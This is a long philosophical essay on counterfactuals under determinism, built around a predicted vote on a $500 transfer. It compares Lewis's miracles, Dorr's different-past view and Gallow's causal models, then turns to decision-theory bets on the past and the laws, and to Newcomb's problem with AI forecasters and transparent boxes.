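Suppose Lewis has the deciding vote on whether to give $500 to a library, and raising his hand at noon counts as a yes. At eleven, a machine scans him and predicts that he will keep his hand down. At half past eleven, it sends the money to a museum instead. At noon he keeps his hand down, as predicted. If he had raised it, would the library have received the money?

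On Lewis's method, the miracle happens about a second before noon. Everything that happened at eleven and half past eleven stays the same, so the forecast would have been wrong. If the transfer is final, the museum keeps the money, and the vote made no difference to who got it.

Backtracking gives the opposite answer. If Lewis had raised his hand, he would have been the sort of person who favours the library, or at least would have been leaning that way at eleven. The machine would have detected this and sent the money to the library. If the transfer is revisable, the two methods agree that the library would get the money. On Lewis's method, the machine would take the money back and send it to the library, while on the backtracking method it would have sent it there to begin with.

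Both ways of talking are legitimate. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, uses Frank Jackson's example of a tenth-floor window above concrete. Someone who isn't suicidal can truly say "if I had jumped, I would have been killed". In another conversation, they can truly say that they would have jumped only if someone had put up a safety net. But they can't combine the two and conclude that they would have been killed despite the net. When we ask what jumping would have caused, we have to leave the net out, since jumping doesn't put one there. Likewise, raising a hand at noon doesn't change what a machine did at eleven, so when we ask about the effects of the vote, we have to keep the forecast as it was.

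This answer depends on the forecast coming before the miracle. If the machine scanned Lewis half a second before he moved, the miracle might come before the scan, and then the forecast could have been different even by Lewis's method. The same can happen with an early forecast if the imagined act requires events to differ much earlier. To be on another continent at noon, for example, Lewis would have had to leave hours before, and the machine wouldn't have found him at his desk.

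### Three claims that can't all be true

Lewis's answer requires a broken law, which many people find hard to accept. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, presents the difficulty as a puzzle. Suppose determinism is true and nothing ever violates the laws. Each of these claims about Lewis seems right:

1. If he had raised his hand, there would have been no miracle.
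2. If he had raised his hand, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If he had raised his hand, something would have been different.

Standard theories also accept that if Q would have been true and R would have been true, then anything that follows from Q and R together would have been true as well. Under determinism, the actual initial conditions and the unbroken laws allow only one history, so by this rule the first two claims imply that everything would have been exactly as it was. Lewis's hand would have been on the desk even if he had raised it, which contradicts the third claim.

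Giving up the third claim would mean that, in a deterministic world, nothing depends on what anyone does. It would also undermine ordinary explanations that have nothing to do with people. Dorr points out that we have no trouble judging whether a bell would ring if a row of dominoes fell, and deterministic laws wouldn't make that judgement mistaken. The remaining options are to reject the first claim, as Lewis does, the second, as Dorr does, or the rule, as Gallow does.

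### Dorr's slightly different past

Dorr argues against miracles with a story about a debate. Frank, a philosopher of physics, has spent his career defending a true deterministic law, and Nancy wrongly maintains that the law has exceptions. If any change to the debate would have required a violation of that law, then putting a glass of water on Frank's lectern would have made Nancy right, and Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake. Dorr finds this implausible.

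Dorr thinks this would also have strange consequences for regret. It seems irrational to regret an act while believing that things would have gone worse without it. Whenever Frank did something foolish, he could console himself that if he hadn't, his life's work would have been wrong.

A defender of Lewis can try to tell an equally odd story about the past. Dorr imagines Lavinia, who has devoted a career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with a certain law, entail that there is no glass on this lectern during this debate. If the laws would have been the same had a glass of water been there, Lavinia would have been wrong. Dorr finds this much easier to accept, because Lavinia chose to devote a career to a claim about that very lectern. If there are deterministic laws, they are probably simple enough for a person to state and believe. But a fact about the early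 universe that settles where a glass stands today would have to specify the positions of a huge number of particles with absurd precision, so nobody could devote a career to it directly.

If Lewis had raised his hand and the laws had still held, the past would have been different all the way back. Lewis worried that small differences grow, so that a lawful history leading to a different act might look nothing like ours long before the act. Dorr agrees that they grow but argues that such a history can match ours closely until shortly before the act. In the best deterministic theories of physics, a small enough change to the starting state makes only small differences over a limited time. We can therefore choose a starting state so close to the actual one that nobody would notice a difference before noon. Because differences can grow rapidly, ones too small to notice at one moment can still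 produce a different act soon after. For each number on a roulette wheel, there is a lawful history that closely matches ours until someone spins the wheel and in which the ball then lands on that number. Dorr expects the same of neurons. For each medically possible pattern of firing, there is a lawful history that closely matches ours until a given moment and in which the neurons fire in that pattern within the next few seconds.

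So a lawful history can contain the scan at eleven, the forecast and the transfer, and still end with Lewis raising his hand. For an ordinary machine, which misses microscopic details, Dorr's approach agrees with Lewis's that if he had raised his hand, the forecast would have been wrong and the museum would have kept the money.

The two approaches give different answers if the laws of nature guarantee that the machine's forecasts are accurate. If Lewis had raised his hand and the laws had held, the machine would have forecast it, provided it still made a forecast, and the library would have received the money. On Lewis's approach, a miracle after the scan would have broken the guarantee, and the museum would still have received the money. Whether his vote made a difference therefore depends on whether the laws would have held if he had raised his hand.

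Another of Dorr's examples also involves forecasters. Suppose everyone in line for the US presidency was in Washington yesterday, and someone says that if a big comet had hit the city, the country would have been left without a president. A comet can't change course quickly without breaking up, so if the laws of nature held, its path would have been different for weeks or longer. Astronomers would probably have seen it coming, and officials would have evacuated the city. Dorr is therefore willing to call the remark false, but also allows a reading in which events on Earth stay the same, for instance because unusual movements of air bent the comet's light away from the telescopes. So even with the laws fixed, we have some freedom to decide whether to keep what the forecasters saw.

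Dorr concludes that an earlier event can depend counterfactually on a later one without being its effect. He can therefore say that the past would have been different if someone had acted differently, without accepting backward causation. Lewis's ramp involves the same kind of dependence on a smaller scale. Suppose a bomb explodes and the flimsy building around it collapses. Keeping the explosion and preventing the collapse would mean strengthening the building, which takes time, so the latest small miracle that prevents the collapse might be one that stops the bomb going off. On Lewis's theory, it may then be true that without the collapse there would have been no explosion, even though the collapse didn't cause the explosion.

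Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, argue that the debate over miracles rests on ignoring how much the meaning of counterfactuals varies with context. The comet example supports their view, since both readings of it are natural. Someone who asks whether a vote would have mattered may therefore need to say which facts to hold fixed.

### Gallow's separate models

Gallow wants to keep all three claims, partly because rejecting either of the first two seems to make causal decision theory recommend foolish bets. In Gallow's account, when we evaluate a causal counterfactual, we hold fixed everything that the imagined change doesn't causally influence. For example, if someone declines a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, we conclude that they would have won, because their choice didn't influence the toss.

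Lewis's hand does not affect whether there is a miracle, so there would have been no miracle. It also does not affect the initial conditions, so they would have been the same. Each conclusion comes from a separate causal model, which is a list of variables with equations that describe how they affect one another.

No single model can imply both conclusions, because Gallow requires the variables in a model to be distinct, with every combination of their values possible. The reason for this requirement is independent of determinism. Suppose a die lands on five, which is both high and odd. A model that treated "high" and "odd" as separate variables could imply that if the die hadn't landed high, it would still have landed odd, or the reverse. Neither seems true. Similarly, the actual initial conditions and the absence of a miracle together guarantee that Lewis's hand stays down, so a model that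 includes his choice can't include both of them. Gallow's theory implies that each would have been the same if he had raised his hand, but it implies nothing about whether both would have been.

According to the theory, raising a hand to vote at noon has no influence on a forecast made at eleven, so the forecast stays the same and the museum keeps the money, with no miracle needed.

Schwarz's 2023 blog post, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, raises eleven objections, and Gallow replies in the comments. In one objection, someone tosses the coin gently with their left hand if you bet and hard with their right hand if you don't. You don't bet, and the coin lands heads. Schwarz thinks it's far from clear that you would have won if you had bet, since the toss would have been different, but Gallow's theory seems to imply that you would. Gallow replies that the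 bet does influence the toss, through the coin's speed, so the simple model is wrong. Schwarz then supposes that both hands give the same probabilities for every speed, and still finds it false that you would have won.

Another objection uses a case of Bennett's, in which a dam bursts and sweeps cars off a valley road. If there had been no cars on the road then, nobody would have died. There would also have been no inquiry into how the cars disappeared, because they would never have driven into the valley. But if we change only whether cars are on the road when the dam bursts, and keep the fact that they had just entered it, the cars vanish and there is an inquiry. Gallow answers that variables carry presuppositions, and that the usual variable for cars entering the road presupposes that they are on it afterwards. Schwarz doesn't see why it should, since it is natural to think that whether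 cars enter the road and whether they are on it afterwards change together.

The most serious objection comes from Schwarz, who expects two correct but partial models to fit into a larger one. Gallow says this would take richer models than the current ones and would be worth working on. Schwarz replies that once the larger model exists, someone can use it to work out what a different choice would have involved. The answer would have to be a miracle, different initial conditions or a logical impossibility, and philosophers have already defended all three. So Gallow's position remains a separate option only as long as nobody finds the larger model. This objection is strong against Gallow's solution to the puzzle but weaker against the answer about the vote, because for an ordinary machine the vote, the forecast and the transfer are distinct events that one model can include.

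### Miracles and interventions compared

A miracle just before the vote, like the card at the foot of the stairs in the kitchen, changes the choice without changing the forecast. Woodward defines an intervention, such as the card, by what it causes and doesn't cause. Lewis wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, so he couldn't use causal terms to say which miracle to imagine.

The answer can be different when many people choose at once. Woodward describes a structure in which one event separately causes a large number of others. Suppose, for example, that a letter goes out to 1,000 voters at ten o'clock and persuades all of them to vote against the library. A machine reads the same letter, forecasts the result and sends the money to the museum. If none of the 1,000 had voted against the library, either their minds changed at noon or the letter was stopped at ten. Changing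 every mind would take 1,000 small miracles, which together make a big one, and Lewis's ranking puts avoiding big miracles first. It therefore prefers the one small miracle that stops the letter, but then the machine would have made a different forecast. So Lewis's ranking implies that the transfer depended on the votes, although the votes didn't cause it.

Woodward's definition avoids this. Stopping the letter doesn't count as an intervention on the votes, because the letter also affects the machine by a separate route. Glynn reaches the same result by stipulating one miracle for each vote, at or just before the vote.

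A second example shows why the details of the miracle matter. A driver in the left lane sees their exit on the right too late to take it, and so misses an appointment's start time. If a miracle then moved the car into the right lane, other drivers might brake or swerve, and the driver might still miss the exit. An intervention excludes such side effects by definition. Glynn instead holds fixed that nobody swerved and no collision happened, adding further miracles where necessary.

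Glynn concludes in the published version of the paper (2013) that causal models work just as well with miracles as with interventions. Woodward (2023), in *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability*, doubts that miracles can replace interventions so easily, because it is unclear where to insert them without already having causal information. Glynn's rule for the voters seems to escape this objection, since it uses only the times of their votes. For Lewis's single vote, it doesn't matter whether we use a miracle or an intervention, because both leave an eleven o'clock forecast in place.

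### Whether a decision could be the miracle

Beebee argues that Lewis can't accept the weak thesis and reject the strong one. In her example, a bidder at a property auction has just been outbid and has a moment to decide whether to go above their limit. They decide not to, and their hand stays down. Lewis would say that they were able to raise it, and that if they had, a small miracle would have happened first. But that miracle could be the bidder's decision to raise their hand. Deciding is something the bidder does, so if they were able to make a decision that would have broken a law, they were able to break a law, which Lewis says nobody can do.

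The argument requires a wider definition of a law-breaking event than the one Lewis used. For Lewis, an event breaks a law of nature only if it couldn't happen in any world where that law holds, as with a stone flying faster than light. A decision to bid doesn't meet this definition, because people often make such decisions without breaking any law. Beebee replies that whether an event breaks a law can depend on the circumstances. Arriving at a pub is usually lawful, but someone who vanishes from their desk and reappears at the pub has surely broken a law by arriving.

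Beebee considers several replies on Lewis's behalf. Lewis could say that a decision, like a raised hand, can't begin until something else has diverged. But the same reasoning would apply to whatever diverged first, so no miracle could ever happen. He could also say that no particular miracle would definitely have happened, because many equally small ones would be enough. Lewis does say this about the raised hand, but he also admits that in some possible worlds one miracle would clearly be the smallest. Beebee sees no reason why that miracle couldn't be a decision.

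A third reply uses the philosopher Michael Smith's account of ability, on which people can do what they do in worlds very similar to ours. This explains why they can raise a hand but can't raise it faster than light. But it doesn't help with the bidder, because a world where the decision is the small miracle is no less similar to ours than one where the miracle comes earlier.

Beebee traces the problem to two views of what laws are. On the Humean view, laws are regularities in events and don't force anything to happen. This makes it easy to accept that someone was able to do something that would have required a broken law, but hard to see why their own acts should never break one. On the necessitarian view, laws constrain events. That explains why people can't break them, but it also suggests Lewis couldn't have raised his hand. Beebee thinks Lewis needs the Humean view for the weak thesis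 and the necessitarian view to reject the strong one.

One way out is to accept the strong thesis in cases like the auction. Lewis mocked the idea of such a power: "A marvellous power indeed! Can you also bend spoons?" A Humean could reasonably reply that there is nothing marvellous about making a bid because a few neurons fired differently. Beebee mentions this option and thinks anyone who takes it needs to defend it openly. Dorr's approach avoids the problem, since no law would have been broken, but it means people must be able to act in ways that would have required a slightly different distant past.

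None of this changes who would have received the $500. If Lewis's decision is itself the miracle, it happens shortly before noon, well after the forecast and the transfer.

### Whether the past limits what people can do

Fischer (2021), in *Local-Miracle Compatibilism*, accepts that Lewis's reply may work against some versions of the consequence argument but argues that it fails against others. The critique relies on a new formulation of the old principle that the past is fixed.

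In one common version of the principle, a person can do something only if doing it is consistent with the actual past and the laws of nature. Under determinism, only the act the person actually performs meets this condition. This version includes no claim about what would have happened if they had acted differently, so Lewis can't answer it by distinguishing two ways in which a law might have been broken. He would have to reject the principle, and a compatibilist has some reason to do so, because the principle comes close to assuming that determinism rules out the ability to act otherwise.

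Dorr gives a further reason to doubt that the past limits people's abilities in this way. The puzzle about what would have happened and the argument about what people can do have parallel premises. Each includes the premise that the past would have stayed the same, which appeals to us because we feel that the past is over and done with. Nearly everyone agrees that at least one premise of the puzzle is false, and Dorr argues that it is this one. If so, the feeling is a poor guide, and we need some other reason to accept the matching premise in the argument about ability. An incompatibilist might have such a reason.

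Gallow criticises a different step, from the claim that the past and the laws are each outside a person's control to the claim that they are jointly outside it. Thomas McKay and David Johnson's counterexample is a coin that someone could have tossed but didn't. The coin didn't land heads, and no choice would have guaranteed that it did. The same is true of tails. But the person did control whether the coin landed neither heads nor tails, because tossing it would have guaranteed one or the other. So the step isn't valid in general, although the example leaves open whether Lewis had any control over the past and the laws together.

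Even if Fischer is right and Lewis couldn't have raised his hand, we can still ask who would have received the money if he had. Similarly, a doctor can ask whether a patient would have survived with a drug that nobody could have supplied in time. If the transfer was final and the machine was ordinary, the museum would have kept the $500.

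## Bets on the past and on the laws: when a true "would have" is no reason to act

If Lewis had raised his hand, something would have broken a law of nature, or the distant past would have been slightly different. This seems harmless as long as nothing anyone wants depends on the laws or the distant past. In 2013 and 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed published bets whose payoffs do depend on them. The bets are a problem for causal decision theory, which ranks options by what would happen if a person took them. They also matter for people whose choices a machine has predicted, because such a person could be right that another choice would have turned out better and still have had no reason to make it.

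### Betting on a miracle

Here is a simplified version of Ahmed's cases. Someone is certain that determinism is true and that nothing ever breaks the laws. They must take one of two bets:

| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet *a* | $10 | $0 |
| Bet *b* | $1 | $11 |

There won't be a miracle, so *a* will pay $10 and *b* will pay $1. The right choice seems obvious. But suppose Lewis is right that choosing otherwise would have taken a miracle:

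- If the person in fact takes *a*, there is no miracle and they get $10. Had they taken *b*, there would have been a miracle and they would have got $11.
- If the person in fact takes *b*, there is no miracle and they get $1. Had they taken *a*, there would have been a miracle and they would have got nothing.

Either way, *b* comes out $1 ahead. If *q* is the person's probability that they will take *a*, the expected payoffs are:

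Bet *a*: *q* × $10 + (1 − *q*) × $0 = $10 × *q*

Bet *b*: *q* × $11 + (1 − *q*) × $1 = $10 × *q* + $1

Causal decision theory therefore recommends *b*, even though the person is certain that *b* will pay them $9 less.

The same problem arises if the past would have been different instead of the laws. Suppose the person is certain what the initial conditions of the universe were, and the columns are now "initial conditions as believed" and "initial conditions different". If choosing otherwise would have required a different past, as Dorr thinks, the same two steps lead to *b*. Gallow concludes that causal decision theory gets into trouble either way. On Gallow's own theory, neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different, so *a* is better.

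### Betting on what one is bound to do

*a* and *b* cause trouble because what the person is betting on would have been different if they had chosen differently. Another of Ahmed's bets causes trouble even though what is bet on stays the same. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* uses a version in which a person decides whether to raise their arm. Let *P* be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together guarantee that the arm stays down.

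| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

A person who is certain of determinism knows that *P* is true if the arm stays down and false if it goes up, so they will win $1 by keeping it down and lose $1 by raising it. But nothing they do now can affect yesterday or the actual laws, so a causal decision theorist treats *P* as already settled, like the contents of Newcomb's closed box, for whom raising the arm is $9 better whether *P* is true or false. Kment compares this to betting that one is not taking that very bet.

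*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) gives an example with higher stakes. Simone is convinced that determinism is true, and she can bet on a proposition *H* about the past. If she bets, she wins a $10,000 car if *H* is true and loses $10 if it is false. She is 99% confident that *H* is true, but she also knows that *H* and the laws of nature together guarantee that she won't bet.

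The usual causal calculation makes the bet look excellent:

Bet: 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90

Refuse: $0

Yet Simone can only lose by betting, because if she bets, *H* is false and she loses $10. On Lewis's method, "if I bet, I would win a car" may well be true. In that sense, whether Simone gets the car depends on her choice. Sandgren and Williamson accept this, and they don't deny that she is able to bet. They argue that a true statement of this kind gives her no reason to bet when she knows that winning would break a law.

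### Crossing out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson propose a rule with three steps:

1. Combine each option with each way things might be, and cross out any combination that the person knows would break a law.
2. For each option, recalculate the probabilities on the assumption that the cases crossed out for that option are false.
3. Work out expected payoffs in the usual causal way with the new probabilities, and choose the best option that still has at least one outcome left.

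For Simone, the first step crosses out betting while *H* is true. The second step raises the probability that *H* is false from 1% to 100%, but only for the purpose of evaluating the bet. The third step gives:

Bet: 1 × (−$10) = −$10

Refuse: $0

Simone should refuse, even though she still thinks *H* is 99% likely. In the arm bet, the rule excludes the cases where the arm is raised and *P* is true, and where it is kept down and *P* is false. This leaves a loss of $1 for raising it and a gain of $1 for keeping it down.

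The rule has no effect on most decisions, even for people who believe in determinism. Someone choosing a number at roulette may accept that all but one of their options would break a law of nature, but they don't know which one wouldn't, so they rule out none of them. The same is true of someone facing Newcomb's problem, and Sandgren and Williamson conclude that this person should still take both boxes.

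Some causal decision theorists, whom Sandgren and Williamson call "die-hard" causalists, think that Simone should bet. Their argument is much like the argument for taking both boxes. The past is settled, Simone is almost sure how, and if she is right, betting would get her a car. Adam Elga, in *Confession of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022), says that people who sympathise with causal decision theory are under some pressure to accept the same reasoning in Ahmed's bet on the past. Sandgren and Williamson reply that the die-hards must explain why it isn't wishful thinking to pursue a result that would require breaking the laws. They add that if the die-hards are right, causal decision theory is already compatible with determinism and needs no repair.

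The comparison with Newcomb's problem is weaker than it seems. A two-boxer occasionally finds the million because the predictor made a mistake, but nobody in Simone's position ever wins the car.

A more moderate defence of causal decision theory is that Simone's confidence should shift as she deliberates. The more she leans towards betting, the less likely *H* becomes and the less attractive the bet. On the philosopher James Joyce's version of the theory, she ends up indifferent between betting and refusing. Sandgren and Williamson think this is still wrong, because someone indifferent may bet. The defence also fails for the arm bet, where raising the arm is $9 better however probable *P* is.

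Joyce and Howard Sobel also deny that such cases are genuine decisions, because there is nothing to decide if each possible state of the world allows only one act. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case in which every state allows two of three acts. One act pays $100 in exactly the circumstances that rule it out, and nothing otherwise. Each of the other two pays $10 whenever the laws allow it. This is a real choice, and choosing the $100 act would be absurd, so a decision theory needs a way to ignore the $100.

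### Betting on the laws without knowing what they imply

The three steps do not solve the problem of betting on the laws. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) describes a scientist who is almost certain that a deterministic theory *L* is true. The scientist is finishing a paper, can either endorse or deny *L* in it, and cares only about being right. They don't know which act *L* predicts, so they have nothing to cross out.

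On Lewis's account of "would have", denying *L* never does worse than endorsing it. Suppose *L* is true. If the scientist endorses it, then *L* would have been violated had they denied it, so the denial would have been correct. If they deny it, then *L* would have been violated had they endorsed it, so the endorsement would have been wrong. Causal decision theory therefore allows the scientist to deny a theory they are almost sure is true.

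Williamson and Sandgren suggest two repairs. One is to let the imagined alternative be an impossible world, with the same past and the same laws but a different act. Daniel Nolan had already argued for such worlds on other grounds, since saying that physics would have been different if someone had dropped a cup sounds as odd as saying that the Big Bang would have been different. The other repair is to read *L* as a claim about the actual world. Even if a different act would have come with different laws, it would not change which laws this world has. On either repair, endorsing *L* is right exactly when *L* is true, so the scientist should endorse it.

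They also argue that Dorr's approach only moves the problem from the laws to the past. Dorr keeps the laws fixed, so the scientist can safely endorse *L*. But a historian who believes in determinism and is almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state could deny that it was ever in that state without doing worse, because the past would have been different if the historian had acted differently.

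Fixing the laws in this way makes the three steps more necessary. Suppose a bet costs $10 if the person actually takes it and pays $100 if they actually don't. Someone who rarely gambles, and who treats what they actually do as a settled fact, would calculate that they should take it. Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine their two theories. They use the later one to work out what would have happened if the person had acted differently, and the earlier one to decide which of these results to ignore. If a physicist tells the scientist that *L* guarantees they won't endorse *L*, then under the combined theory the scientist should deny *L*.

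Kment objects that this takes two repairs, and that even the combination fails in some cases. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 60% chance of landing tails. Raising the arm now wins $1 if *P* is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if *P* is true and the coin landed tails. A person who is certain of determinism knows that *P* is false if they raise their arm and true if they keep it down. Raising it therefore wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a 40% chance, while keeping it down wins if the coin landed tails, which has a 60% chance. But both winning and losing are consistent with the laws whichever they do, so according to Kment, Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes neither outcome. If the person thinks *P* is 50% likely, the causal calculation values raising the arm at 70 cents and keeping it down at 30 cents, so it favors raising the arm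 even though keeping it down is more likely to win.

### Treating Newcomb's problem differently

Kment's own proposal is that a person should hold fixed the facts the decision doesn't affect, which include the laws and usually the whole past, and evaluate each option on the assumption that those facts allow it. In the arm bet, assuming that they allow raising the arm means assuming that *P* is false, and on that assumption raising it loses $1.

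In general, Kment's rule agrees with evidential decision theory when a person is certain that facts beyond their influence determine their choice, and with causal decision theory when they are certain that such facts don't. When they are unsure, the value of an option is a weighted average of its values under the two theories.

Under Kment's rule, the advice about Newcomb's boxes depends on whether the player is certain that the past and the laws determine their choice. Suppose the player believes that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that the closed box is as likely to be full as empty. If they are certain of determinism, the rule gives the evidential figures, and one-boxing is $979,000 better. If they think the past and the laws make one choice 99.99% likely without guaranteeing it, the rule gives the causal figures, and two-boxing is $1,000 better. The causal figures stay the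 same as that likelihood approaches 100%, and they switch to the evidential figures only when the player becomes certain of determinism.

Kment replies that the player's confidence about the box jumps too. Without determinism, assuming that one-boxing is possible gives the player no information about the forecast, so they remain 50% confident that the box is full. With determinism, one-boxing is possible only if the player is going to do it, so their confidence rises to 99%. This explains the jump but doesn't make it easier to accept, because a person's choice between the boxes would depend on their view of fundamental physics, and the predictor's record is no evidence about physics.

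McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, still recommends two-boxing and attributes the problem in Ahmed's cases to an overly rigid account of "would have". Like Holguín and Teitel, McNamara thinks the meaning of "would have" statements varies with context. On McNamara's account, the questions at issue in a decision determine which facts to hold fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the closed box, and holding the answer fixed makes two-boxing $1,000 better. For the scientist, the question is whether *L* is true, and holding the answer fixed favours endorsing *L*.

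McNamara's version of the bet on the past involves two questions: whether a particular past state occurred, and whether a law *L* holds that would make this state settle the person's choice. Nobody can hold both answers fixed while imagining a different choice, so McNamara holds neither fixed. The calculation then matches the evidential one, and the sensible bet gains about $1 while the other loses about $1.

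Much depends on which questions count. Someone could object that the relevant question in Newcomb's problem is whether the predictor is accurate, and holding its accuracy fixed would favour one-boxing. McNamara replies that this would be backtracking, and also cites Joyce's point that people facing a genuine Newcomb problem believe they can make the forecast wrong, even if they are certain they won't.

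### Elga's dilemma

Elga argues that the conflict goes deeper than any particular account of "would have". Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out the proof. Let *D* be a deterministic theory that a person is confident is true, and let *H* now say that the past was such that, under *D*, the person will raise their hand. The person faces two problems:

- *A bet on the laws:* Raising the hand wins a prize if *D* is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if *D* is false.
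- *A Newcomb problem:* The person gets $1 million if *H* is true, whatever they do, and an extra $1,000 if they keep their hand down.

A causal decision theorist wants to raise the hand in the bet and keep it down in the Newcomb problem. Suppose that when the person imagines raising their hand, they give *D* a probability of 95%. *D* allows the hand to go up only if *H* is true, so *H* must be at least 95% likely too. For the extra $1,000 to be worth taking, *H* must be about as likely when they imagine keeping the hand down. But if *H* is true and the hand stays down, *D* is false. So *D* must be about 95% likely to be false when they imagine keeping the hand down, and betting against *D* looks about as good as betting on it. Elga proves that if a single method of supposing gives zero probability to anything *D* rules out, it can't give both desired answers for every size of the two prizes.

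McNamara replies that the Newcomb problem in the proof is really a bet on the past, so a causal decision theorist needn't keep their hand down. Fusco instead defends both answers by denying that the person must use the same probabilities in both problems. As people deliberate, they learn what they are likely to do, which changes their view of what a predictor has forecast.

In Fusco's example, someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very accurate predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast staying, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast going. The person starts out 75% confident that it forecast staying. Staying therefore has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75, so they begin to settle on staying, which makes them even more confident that it forecast staying. In a second problem, the predictor has put $20 in the person's bank account if it forecast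 staying, and there is $5 in Secaucus either way. Going is now $5 better whatever the forecast was. As the person settles on going, they become confident that it forecast going, even though they again started out 75% confident that it forecast staying.

If both offers apply to the same trip, the person can't hold both final sets of probabilities at once. Fusco replies that combining the offers creates a new problem with its own payoffs. With the original 75% confidence, going is worth $23.75 and staying is worth $22.50, but neither option is better under every possible forecast, so the combined case isn't a Newcomb problem.

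Fusco's reply undermines the step from Elga's proof to the conclusion that causal decision theory is inconsistent. But it doesn't show that the person betting on *P* should keep their arm down, because raising it has the same $9 advantage however confident they are.

### Whether a reliable forecast is like a law

A one-boxer who gets the million can truly say, on Lewis's method, "if I had taken both boxes, I would have had $1,000 more". According to Sandgren and Williamson, whether this was a reason to take both depends on what the person knew. If they knew that the laws of nature guaranteed the predictor's accuracy, they should have excluded two outcomes from their deliberation, taking both boxes with the million inside and taking one box with nothing inside. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The statement about the extra $1,000 is still true, but it describes an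 outcome the person knew the laws ruled out.

An AI forecaster's accuracy normally has no such guarantee. Suppose the arm bet depends on an AI's forecast instead of on *P*. Raising the arm wins $10 if the AI forecast that it would stay down and loses $1 otherwise. Keeping it down wins $1 if the AI forecast that and loses $10 otherwise. If the AI is right 99% of the time for each choice, people who raise their arm lose 89 cents on average and people who keep it down gain 89 cents. But one in a hundred of those who raise it wins $10 without breaking any law of nature. This is a small Newcomb problem, and Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes none of its outcomes, so the causal calculation still favors raising the arm by $9.

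At 99.99% accuracy, winners are rarer but still possible. Even a perfect record would not prove them impossible, since a forecaster that is wrong once in 10,000 times has about a 37% chance of getting 10,000 forecasts right in a row.

Some philosophers doubt that so much should depend on the difference between a tiny chance and none. Teddy Seidenfeld objected to theories that give different advice for a predictor that is certain to be right and one that is almost certain to be right. Ahmed argued that any fallible predictor is equivalent to a lottery between one that is certainly right and one that is certainly wrong. A rule that crosses out outcomes in each case would then favour one-boxing every time. Sandgren and Williamson reply that "the predictor is right" is not a kind of state their calculation uses, because it doesn't specify what each option would bring about. They add that a tiny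 drop in confidence can matter when it marks the change from impossible to possible.

They are less sure about someone who is only 99% confident that an outcome would break a law. They consider three standards for crossing it out: certainty, high confidence and knowledge. An AI forecast would not usually meet even the lower standards, because being 99% confident that a forecast is right is different from being 99% confident that the laws rule out its being wrong. In the kitchen, for example, the person's decision rule excluded asking for tea on a coffee morning, and the forecast was only evidence about the rule.

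Kment's advice doesn't depend on the forecaster's accuracy either. A player who is certain that the past and the laws determine their choice should take one box even if the forecaster sometimes makes mistakes, and a player who is certain that they don't should take both even if the forecaster is almost never wrong. Both accounts therefore treat a very reliable AI forecast as strong evidence and not as a law, but they differ on when a person should act on that evidence.

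An infallible source of news about the future would be a harder case. Sandgren and Williamson tentatively suggest that a person told by an oracle or time traveller that they will die in tomorrow's battle might reasonably ignore outcomes in which they survive. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues that knowing the consequences of a choice in advance only raises old problems for causal decision theory in a new form.

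## The transparent boxes: a person who sees what the predictor did

In 2006 Gary Drescher published a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, instead of one being closed, so the person can see what the predictor did before choosing. In *Functional Decision Theory*'s description, the predictor forecasts only what the person would do if they saw $1,000 in the first box and $1,000,000 in the second. If it forecasts that they would leave the $1,000 behind, it puts the million in the second box. Otherwise it leaves that box empty. As before, it is right 99% of the time.

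Suppose the person walks in and sees that both boxes are full. They are now in the position of Nozick's onlooker, who could see the contents and hoped the person choosing would take both. Taking both boxes brings $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than taking only the second. Their choice determines whether they get the extra $1,000 and whether the forecast was right, but it can't remove the million dollars they can see. Yet people who would take both boxes on seeing them full find the second box empty in 99 cases out of 100.

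### Three ways to work out the payoff

MacDermott and colleagues use their causal diagrams to compare three calculations. Each gives an average payoff, written E:

Condition on the choice: E(payoff | choice = c, seen = s)

Intervene on the choice: E(payoff | do(choice = c), seen = s)

Intervene on the decision rule: E(payoff | do(rule = r))

The first is evidential decision theory and the second is causal decision theory. The third is *functional decision theory* as MacDermott and colleagues define it. Under this theory, a person should choose as if they were deciding what their decision rule outputs wherever that rule is run or modelled.

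When the box is closed, the person has seen nothing relevant, so the first formula favours taking one box and the second favours taking both, as usual. Intervening on the rule also favours taking one box, because the forecast changes along with the rule.

Making the boxes transparent adds an arrow to the diagram, because the person now sees what the predictor did and the forecast can affect the choice. When the box was closed, the choice was evidence about its contents only because both reflected the person's rule. Someone who can see the million already knows it is there, so the choice adds no evidence. Conditioning on the choice therefore gives $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking one, the same figures as intervening on it. The evidential verdict changes to taking both boxes.

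The third formula leaves out what the person has seen. A rule now has to cover two situations, a full second box and an empty one, so there are four possible rules:

| On seeing the second box full | On seeing it empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
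| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

The best rule is to take the $1,000 only when the million is missing. So someone who follows functional decision theory and sees two full boxes takes only the one with the million.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that this verdict depends on ignoring the observation, which they call *updatelessness*, as well as on choosing a rule. If the person compared rules while taking it as given that the box in front of them is full, taking both boxes would again be $1,000 better.

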